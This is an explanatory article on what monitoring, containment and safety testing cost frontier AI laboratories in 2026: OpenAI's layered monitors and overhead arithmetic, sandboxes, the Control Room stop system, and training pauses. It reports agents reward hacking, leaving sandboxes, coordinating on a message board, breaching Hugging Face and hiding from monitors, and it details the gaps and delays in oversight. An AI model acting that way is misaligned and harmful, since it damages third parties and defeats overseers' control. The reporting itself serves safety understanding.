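# The compute cost of monitoring and containing frontier AI training, and whether laboratories will keep paying it

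## What monitoring, containment and safety testing mean while a model is being trained

An AI model begins to run code, use software tools and work through long tasks well before its maker releases it. Companies use monitoring, containment and safety testing to observe and limit that activity. These measures take computing power, or compute, that could otherwise be used to make the model more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that monitoring alone used roughly one unit of compute for every five used to run the models being monitored.

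Models of this kind are frontier models, the most capable that exist or are in development at a given time. The companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called laboratories, although they are now large businesses.

### How training works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to compute which fragment of text is likely to come next. Training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and code, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the model assigns a higher probability to the fragments that actually came next. During this stage the model has no tools and only predicts existing text, so it takes no actions that anyone could monitor.

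Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, and in this stage the model acts. It receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a computer to work on. It writes out some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then issues a command. Software runs the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and continues in the same way until it submits an answer or reaches a set limit. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores it. After many rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of tasks. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is called an agent.

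The model's weights stay fixed during a rollout. The model is running inference, as it does when it answers a customer's question. Only the later adjustment of the weights is training in the narrow sense, and it uses separate compute. A rollout produces a record of the chain of thought, the commands and their results, and the numbers that pass through the model's internal layers. Another program can examine this record while the agent is still working, and a person can stop the run. Tests of a model take the same form as rollouts but without the weight adjustment, so a laboratory can monitor them with the same methods.

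A laboratory has good reason to monitor a model during training and not only at the end, because the training score is a stand-in for what the laboratory wants. Earning that score in a way nobody intended is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) compares agents to amoral students whose teacher is mostly out of the room. The hacking can be elaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was given the task of recreating a software package. The agent found a hole in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such complex cheating became more frequent during one training run, and that the run then reinforced it. A laboratory that inspects only finished models would find this behaviour after training had already strengthened it.

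### What each safeguard does

Containment limits what a model can reach during training or testing. It usually means running the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. An agent learning to edit slide presentations, for example, gets a sandbox containing the presentation and little else. If the laboratory also cuts the internet connection, the agent cannot look up the answer online, and a mistaken command cannot damage anything outside the sandbox.

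Sandboxes sometimes leak, however, and monitoring exists partly for that case. It involves checking a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and use little compute, then passes suspicious cases to automated reviewers that need more. During a training run in September 2026, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Monitoring did not prevent the breach, but it did shorten it. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also counts such flags across the steps of an RL run and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the run, as it explains in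 *How we measure alignment*.

Alignment training tries to make the model itself behave as its developers intend. After the events of July, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and then asking about it or stopping. A model that learned this would stop working on an unsolvable puzzle instead of breaking into a system to find the solution.

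When the monitor flags a rollout, OpenAI keeps the rollout in the training data and does not lower its score. The reason, according to the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI's account of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), is that a model that loses reward when its chain of thought reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. Under this approach, the compute used for monitoring gives the laboratory information and a chance to intervene, but does not directly improve the model.

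A safety evaluation is a test for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour, during development or before release. In early August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and the results showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, "critical" is the tier for models that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on their own. The finding triggered stricter monitoring and isolation for everything involving Astra.

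A model may recognise that it is in such a test and behave differently, though not always better. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being graded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results are still somewhat useful for comparing models. They are weaker evidence of how often a given model will misbehave, which is one reason to monitor real workloads as well.

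A safety evaluation can also be dangerous, because a laboratory may test the most a model can do by running it with fewer restraints than it would for customers.

### The Hugging Face incident

That was the arrangement in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models on a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called the flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got online, set up an improvised message board to share their discoveries, and began to look for answers in other organisations' systems. Goodfire put the number of these agents in the hundreds. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.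 They then turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The main driver of the incident was a model that OpenAI had built for internal research only. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass the test throughout. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

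On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert from ordinary security monitoring about an odd use of credentials, which led it to the agents. They had first run code at Hugging Face eight days earlier, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion three days before the alert. The behaviour had begun by 12 May, when an agent left the first note for other agents during a training run. Before the end of that month, an internal team saw both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

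At the time, OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour on many of its frontier RL runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. But OpenAI acknowledged in its account of 26 August that "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising these kinds of behaviour, so the replay was an easier test than the next incident will be. Even so, a margin of more than a day leaves room for considerable error, and some monitoring would very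 likely have been better than none.

Cheaper precautions were also missing. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI recalls in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, and only later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security problem calls for stronger containment, whereas misaligned strategies call for people or automated systems to keep reading what the models are doing, and the cost of that monitoring grows with every rollout.

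The incident alone does not explain the new spending. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it acknowledged that the incident had underscored their urgency. The Astra results, which arrived less than three weeks after the breach was discovered, also suggested that the safeguards were urgent.

### The announcement of 18 August 2026

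OpenAI announced the new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it also said it had paused some of its training. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had left out some other work with tools. The new rules required monitoring for all RL training and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI also required monitoring of all inference with tools, such as when a researcher uses the model to write code.

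The rules raised OpenAI's coverage, the fraction of a laboratory's model activity that it monitors. The August requirement did not apply to pretraining, RL without tools or work on weaker models. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking, and to all internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent.

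On the cost, OpenAI wrote that its "current estimates put monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and added that "the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads". As a formula:

monitoring overhead = compute spent on monitoring ÷ inference compute being monitored

If a batch of monitored rollouts takes 1,000 hours of chip time, the monitors take about 200 hours more. This figure leaves out the compute used to adjust the weights, everything OpenAI runs unmonitored, and the engineering work and delays that containment causes. It is also an average over widely different workloads, and OpenAI gave neither the range nor the mix. The average could therefore rise or fall because OpenAI changed which experiments it ran, even if it monitored each kind as closely as before.

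The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* omits the denominator from its headline but gives it in the text. The outlet also notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory is giving up a large or small part of its computing power. In an interview that the newsletter thezvi quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had "shifted" "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, which suggests that the compute came out of other work.

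OpenAI also did not say how long it would keep paying. It promised no minimum level of spending and did not commit to keeping the requirement for any set period. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, which leaves OpenAI to cover all of it. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort was genuine but expected its length and robustness to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

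It is unclear who would notice if the spending fell. The estimate comes from OpenAI and covers a system that OpenAI runs internally, often on models that nobody else can use. In July, an entire set of cybersecurity evaluations ran without the monitors. The public learned of this in August, after the agents had broken into another company.

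## How layered monitoring uses compute

OpenAI's monitoring system works in stages because fully investigating every rollout could easily use more compute than the rollouts themselves. The version the company described on 29 October 2026 has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a group of people who respond to alerts. The first layer uses little enough compute to run on nearly everything. The later layers use much more per case, so total compute use stays manageable only if few cases reach them.

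### Activation probes

A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each one. An activation probe, which is OpenAI's Layer 0, is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a score for a pattern that worries the laboratory. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built such probes to detect reward hacking and described them as efficient enough to run in real time.

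The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a list of 10,000 activations, that takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion. At these illustrative sizes, ten thousand probes would add 0.1 percent to the model's arithmetic. Moving and storing the activations may well take more resources than the probes' arithmetic.

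Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published systems that start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Both systems monitor for misuse by customers rather than misaligned behaviour by the model.

OpenAI set its probes to catch as many real problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). This makes sense for a first filter because the next layer can dismiss a false alarm with a moderate amount of compute, but it never receives a problem that the probes miss.

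To find out what the probes miss, OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity that they did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. If the probes flag a fraction f of the traffic, the next layer receives

q1 = f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

If the probes flag 10 percent, for example, the next layer receives 14.5 percent. The random sample adds the other 4.5 points, and that extra compute is used to measure how good the probes are.

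The sample is useful for estimating how many bad cases are in the unflagged traffic. If it contains three, the laboratory can estimate a total of about sixty. It is unreliable for catching a single event, which has only a 5 percent chance of being selected. A recurring behaviour is much easier to find. If it occurs 45 times, and each occurrence has an independent 5 percent chance of selection, the sample will include at least one occurrence about 90 percent of the time.

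Frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer, so all of this activity gets a check that uses more compute. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity" of the probes, which could mean that they flag too much of this activity to save much compute. If they flagged 80 percent, the random sample would add another 1 percent, and the next layer would still have to read 81 percent of the traffic. Or OpenAI may not yet trust the probes with its riskiest work, in which capable models have access to tools and sensitive systems. The second explanation fits better with the company's doubts about unfamiliar misalignment.

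### The reviewer

That check is Layer 1, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. People could not do this at the necessary scale. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of an agent that writes more than 10,000 lines of complex code, which no person could practically review.

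In frontier RL runs and Codex traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of every turn, when the agent stops and returns a response. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some turns last a long time, and OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes. When the reviewer finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an investigator.

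A reviewer can be as large as the agent it monitors and still use much less computing time, because it mostly reads. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but has to write new text one token at a time. The saving shrinks if the reviewer reasons at length before each verdict or has to reread old material.

More frequent checks use more compute because the reviewer rereads background material each time. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, and at each check the reviewer reads the new text plus 20,000 tokens of background. Ten checks require 400,000 tokens of reading and twenty require 600,000, so doubling the frequency increases the reading by half. The laboratory can avoid some of this extra computation by storing and reusing earlier results.

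The choice of reviewer model also affects how many cases the system catches. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT‑5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using two related models, GPT‑5.6 Terra and GPT‑5.6 Luna. According to Diario TI, part of the difference arose because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Even so, a laboratory that saves compute by switching to a weaker reviewer should expect to miss more cases.

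Researchers' use of coding agents gives some idea of how much monitors have to read. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay, and its researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If monitoring this work added the average 20 percent to these amounts, it would cost about $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for the one at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since its prices presumably include a margin. Coding work may cost more or less to monitor than the average.

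### Investigators and network logs

Layer 2 is itself an agent. It runs only on cases the reviewer flags, but it can spend much longer on each. It can look up what an evaluation was supposed to test, read the monitored agent's transcripts across several context windows and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

The compute an investigation uses depends more on how puzzling the case is than on how long the original rollout was. An agent might run a single odd command in a few seconds, and the investigator might then need to read hours of earlier work to understand why. A monitoring layer can therefore use several times as much compute as the activity it examines.

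OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent that has left its sandbox or entered a system without permission. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study even when it poses no immediate danger. Some of the monitoring compute is therefore used for research as well as protection, and a laboratory that wanted only to be alerted to incidents could leave out the research.

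Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, other system records and information from past incidents. OpenAI uses it for sensitive workloads, including RL runs, evaluations and internal Codex use. For example, a transcript may show that an agent tried to contact an outside server, and the network log shows whether the connection succeeded. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases at this stage to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

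This cross-check runs on the fewest cases, but each one can take a lot of compute because the agent may have to search records from many machines over a long period to find the few entries that matter. The laboratory must also collect and keep logs for all its sensitive work, even though nobody will investigate the great majority of them. In workloads that skip Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

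### Human response and the cost of false alarms

A high-priority security alert usually reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of being raised, according to NDTV Profit. The teams review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the incident. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, they should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts can now pause a workload automatically. In October the company was also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody had dismissed a critical alert after 30 minutes.

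OpenAI cannot apply this arrangement in full to all traffic because there are too many false alarms. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts for other traffic go out only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI. The automated layers still examine Codex traffic, so the company still pays for the compute, but its staff respond less quickly than they would with alerts.

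False alarms are hard to avoid when real incidents are rare, even with a good reviewer. Suppose a laboratory produces a million rollouts, and in 100 of them the agent does something that warrants intervention. The reviewer catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless rollouts. The investigators then receive 10,089 cases, of which 9,999, or more than 99 percent, are false alarms.

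The investigators can still be worth the money. If they recognise all 90 real cases and dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms, people receive about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real. Without the investigators, people would have to review all 10,089 alerts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a laboratory might accept an expensive second check. It uses compute in place of engineers' time, and engineers are harder to add overnight.

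### The overhead formula

The cost of the automated layers can be written as a sum:

overhead = c0 + q1·c1 + q2·c2 + q3·c3

Here c0 is the compute used by the probes, c1 by the reviewer, c2 by the investigators and c3 by the cross-check against logs. Each is a multiple of the compute used by the activity that the layer examines, so c2 = 4 means an investigation uses four times as much compute as the agent did. Each q is the fraction of the monitored traffic that reaches the layer.

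An invented example shows how the sum can reach OpenAI's figure. Suppose the traffic skips the probes, as in a frontier RL run, so that c0 is zero. The reviewer reads everything (q1 = 1) at a cost of 0.15. Investigators examine 1 percent of the traffic at a cost of 4, and the cross-check covers 0.1 percent at a cost of 10:

overhead = 0 + 1 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 4 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.20

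Of every 200 hours of monitoring, the reviewer uses 150, the investigators 40 and the cross-check 10. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Sum | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Halve the reviewer's cost, or the traffic it reads | 0.075 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Halve the investigators' cost, or the traffic they examine | 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.01 | 0.18 |
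| Halve the cross-check's cost, or the traffic it covers | 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.005 | 0.195 |
| Add probes at a cost of 0.01 that filter nothing out | 0.01 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.21 |

The reviewer accounts for the largest share of the compute in this example because it is the only compute-intensive layer that reads everything. The cross-check uses far more compute per case but adds little to the total.

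The fraction of traffic that the reviewer passes on is the number most likely to rise sharply. If the reviewer flagged 5 percent of traffic instead of 1 percent, the investigators alone would use 0.20 and the total would rise to 0.36. If the cross-check also received five times as many cases, the total would reach 0.40, twice what it is at 1 percent. A new model or an unfamiliar kind of task could cause such a jump by confusing the reviewer into raising false alarms, even if the monitoring software stayed the same.

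A laboratory also has to measure these fractions as shares of compute, because long rollouts use more of it than short ones. If the reviewer flags 1 percent of rollouts but each of those is ten times as long as the average, the investigators have to examine 10 percent of the traffic. If they use 4 units of compute per unit of traffic, they add 0.40 to the overhead, twice the total in the original example. This may be a realistic problem, since in July the agents misbehaved mostly on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, and hard tasks tend to take longer.

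Probes could reduce the overhead considerably. Suppose they add 0.01 and pass on 14.5 percent of the traffic to the reviewer, including the random sample. The reviewer's contribution then falls from 0.15 to about 0.02, and the total overhead falls to about 0.08. This assumes the probes pass on every case the reviewer would have flagged. If they miss some, part of the saving comes from failing to investigate real problems.

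The formula covers only the monitoring of work that would have happened anyway. OpenAI said in December that it also gives "considerable compute" to auditor agents, which change tasks and environments to find out how a model might misbehave. That work is a form of safety evaluation, and a laboratory has to budget for it separately.

### Whether the August figure still applies

When OpenAI published its 20 percent estimate in August, it described the system somewhat differently. It wrote that activation classifiers ran on every token the model generated and passed possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. By October, frontier RL runs and Codex traffic were skipping these classifiers. OpenAI may have changed the design in between, or the August description may have left out these exceptions.

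The difference affects which components use the most compute. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026), which describes the August design, attributes the extra 20 percent to the investigating agents. That is plausible if the probes filtered out most of the traffic. With the invented compute figures above, and with the probes passing on 14.5 percent, the investigators would have to examine about 4 percent of the traffic for the overhead to reach 20 percent. In the October design, the reviewer reads all the frontier RL traffic and could account for most of the overhead by itself. A laboratory would save the most compute in the August design by reducing false alarms, and in the October design by making the reviewer use less compute.

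There is little sign of a newer estimate. NDTV Profit and Diario TI report none in their coverage of the October post, and OpenAI's 3 December post on measuring alignment does not include one either.

The average may well have changed since August, because the system now covers more kinds of work. A version of it also monitors some of what customers do with OpenAI's most capable models. This version can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, but it does not routinely send cases to the company's human reviewers. Additions that need proportionally less compute to monitor lower the average but raise the total, so a lower percentage in a future announcement would not by itself mean that OpenAI was using less compute for monitoring. For example, if OpenAI monitored 1,000 hours of inference at 20 percent and then added another 1,000 hours at 8 percent, its overhead would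 fall to 14 percent, but the compute it used for monitoring would rise from 200 hours to 280.

### How quickly the system raises an alarm

Detection took about 30 minutes in the replay of the July incident and at most 15 minutes in the real case in September. These times are the best evidence of what the spending on monitoring achieves, but both come from OpenAI's account of its own system.

Before a human can respond to an agent's action, the action has to wait for the next check, the automated layers have to examine it, and an alert has to reach someone. If checks run every 30 minutes, an action taken at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. The alert may take another 15 minutes to reach the right people. A laboratory can shorten the wait for a check by using more compute. Checking every 15 minutes would reduce the average wait to seven and a half minutes but require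 twice as many reviews.

OpenAI's monitoring is asynchronous, so training continues while the monitors review what the agents have done. This keeps expensive chips busy, but an agent has already acted by the time a monitor raises an alert. Whether 15 or 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the incident. In July the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, so a few minutes either way would have made little difference. If an agent could do serious damage in five minutes, a laboratory would need containment or an automatic block.

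Two incidents also cannot show how often the system works. Detection times cover only the incidents it caught, so the ones it missed do not affect the average. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. The company tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but the October post gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI. Without those rates, outsiders can compare the 20 percent with other costs but cannot work out how much the monitoring reduces risk.

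The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, shares OpenAI's uncertainty. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks in July and August on a pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from their report. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found, and that one correction was still under way at the end of October.

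## What containment costs in engineering, idle machines and delay

OpenAI's 20 percent overhead is the compute its monitors use divided by the inference compute they examine, so it leaves out most containment costs. It does not count staff time, such as a month an engineer spends rebuilding a sandbox. A paused training run produces no rollouts to monitor, so it adds nothing to either number. If OpenAI stopped half of its monitored work for two weeks, both numbers would fall by half and the overhead would still be 20 percent.

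The missing costs may well be large. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Some of the measures mainly take up engineers' time, while others use compute or stop machines that could be working.

### Sandboxes, virtual machines and sealed clusters

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers that the company built around its models after the July incident. Besides the sandbox, a virtual machine separates the job from the physical computer it runs on, and a set of network barriers cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. An agent that gets through one barrier should run into the next.

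Sandboxes mainly take up staff time. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by the Greek technology outlet InfoCom said in September that training jobs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of those changes can open a gap in a sandbox or stop a job from working, so someone has to check them. The compute cost is probably modest, because an agent's commands mostly run on ordinary processors while the scarcer AI chips run the model.

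Virtual machines add some computing work, since each one runs its own operating system and takes time to start. If starting one takes 30 seconds and a rollout lasts half an hour, the rollout takes less than 2 percent longer, and the AI chips can work on other rollouts in the meantime. Moving existing jobs into the new environments takes longer. In August OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until engineers had moved and upgraded them, so a shortage of staff time also reduced the time those workloads could run.

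Some training tasks need web pages, which a cluster cut off from the internet cannot fetch. OpenAI therefore built a large, indexed collection of stored pages and simulated online environments. Staff have to assemble and update this collection, and it takes up storage. A model trained on stored copies may also turn out to be worse at using the live web, and a compute budget would not show that loss of quality.

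Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned of a much heavier burden. He told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify this for a company acting alone.

After July, OpenAI first tried partial isolation. It reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When the company later set its own agents to attack these services, they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one, and closing these gaps took more engineering.

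OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A shared service is a program that many jobs rely on, such as one that fetches software packages. One team can maintain it for everyone, but a flaw in it exposes every job that uses it, and in July the agents exploited weaknesses of this kind. Without the shared service, teams have to maintain their own copies or manage without one. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the access that people and programs hold permanently, so researchers may now have to ask for access they used to have.

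Anthropic is doing similar work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It is also replacing other suppliers' software with its own, partly using its model Claude, which shifts some of the cost from staff to compute. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. If each of those 100 costs $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, the transfer costs $100 million a year. The capability research they would have done instead may be worth more than their pay.

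### Attack testing and Control Room

Continuous attack testing is the containment measure that uses the most compute. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. Business Standard reports that this used a "vast amount of computing power" but gives no figure. The attacking models are also frontier models with tools, so OpenAI presumably has to monitor them too.

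The tests then create work for engineers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI therefore had to deal with outside developers as well as its own systems.

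The exercise partly reassured OpenAI, which said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while those agents hid from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement does not rule out difficult routes, which a more capable model may find easier. A laboratory would have to repeat the tests with each new model, so this cost is likely to recur.

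Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, lets the company stop research jobs centrally. Each job has an ID, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). When a job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. To cope with the number of requests, the system stores recent permissions, so the model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop.

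Checking an ID takes almost no compute. The larger burden is on staff, because every job that uses a model as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe. The system can also waste machine time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's process may keep running after the job loses access to the model, so it may occupy machines while achieving little. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not said how often it has stopped jobs this way, or how many of the stops were false alarms.

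If Control Room fails, all inference requests are refused until it recovers. This rule already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In an August post quoted by thezvi, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, had asked whether people would accept such a rule for monitoring.

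The cost of Control Room's failures should be tolerable if the service is reliable. If it works 99.9 percent of the time and governs a cluster of 100,000 chips, each worth $3 an hour, it would be unavailable for just under nine hours a year. That would waste about $2.6 million of chip time, and false alarms could easily cost more.

Engineers can reduce that cost with practice. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI deliberately made its first controls conservative after an earlier pause in internal use of a model built for long tasks, and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

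### Pauses, holds and delays in 2026

Delays are easier for outsiders to follow than engineering costs, although nearly all the dates come from the laboratories. OpenAI announced in August that a two-week RL pause had finished, some Astra work was waiting for secure environments, and a separate, larger run was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported the restrictions on Astra on 7 August. The larger run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the shelving of a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to 28 September.

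Anthropic disclosed its first pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on X: "We've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He also warned that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

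Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It is scornful of the announcement but still accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

| Date | Laboratory | What stopped or waited | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
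| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos, a frontier model | Hold ended in June | Tech Trenches |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier model inference in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Jobs resumed case by case | OpenAI |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Ended | OpenAI |
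| From 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | A significant number of workloads still awaited migration on 18 August | Axios; OpenAI |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | Largest planned frontier RL run | Resumed | OpenAI's *Path to Astra* |
| Disclosed 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber evaluations | RL environments paused for several weeks | Anthropic's August post |
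| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | Ended after 11 days; training resumed without live internet access | The Tribune; Business Standard |
| From 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | OpenAI still cited it as a model held back on 18 November | KTVU; OpenAI |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Start planned for January, with a possible extension | IANS |
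| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | On hold until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Freedom Bunker |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on future models | 14-day wait, with safety work exempt | Freedom Bunker |

Some of these periods overlap, so adding them would overstate the time lost. They also cause different losses. A pause in training can leave chips idle, while a postponed release reduces what a finished model earns.

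Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to using a new model for research that would make later models more capable. Researchers can continue that work with an older model, so the cost is whatever extra progress the new model would have brought in those two weeks. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly it observes the wait.

### The price of a two-week pause

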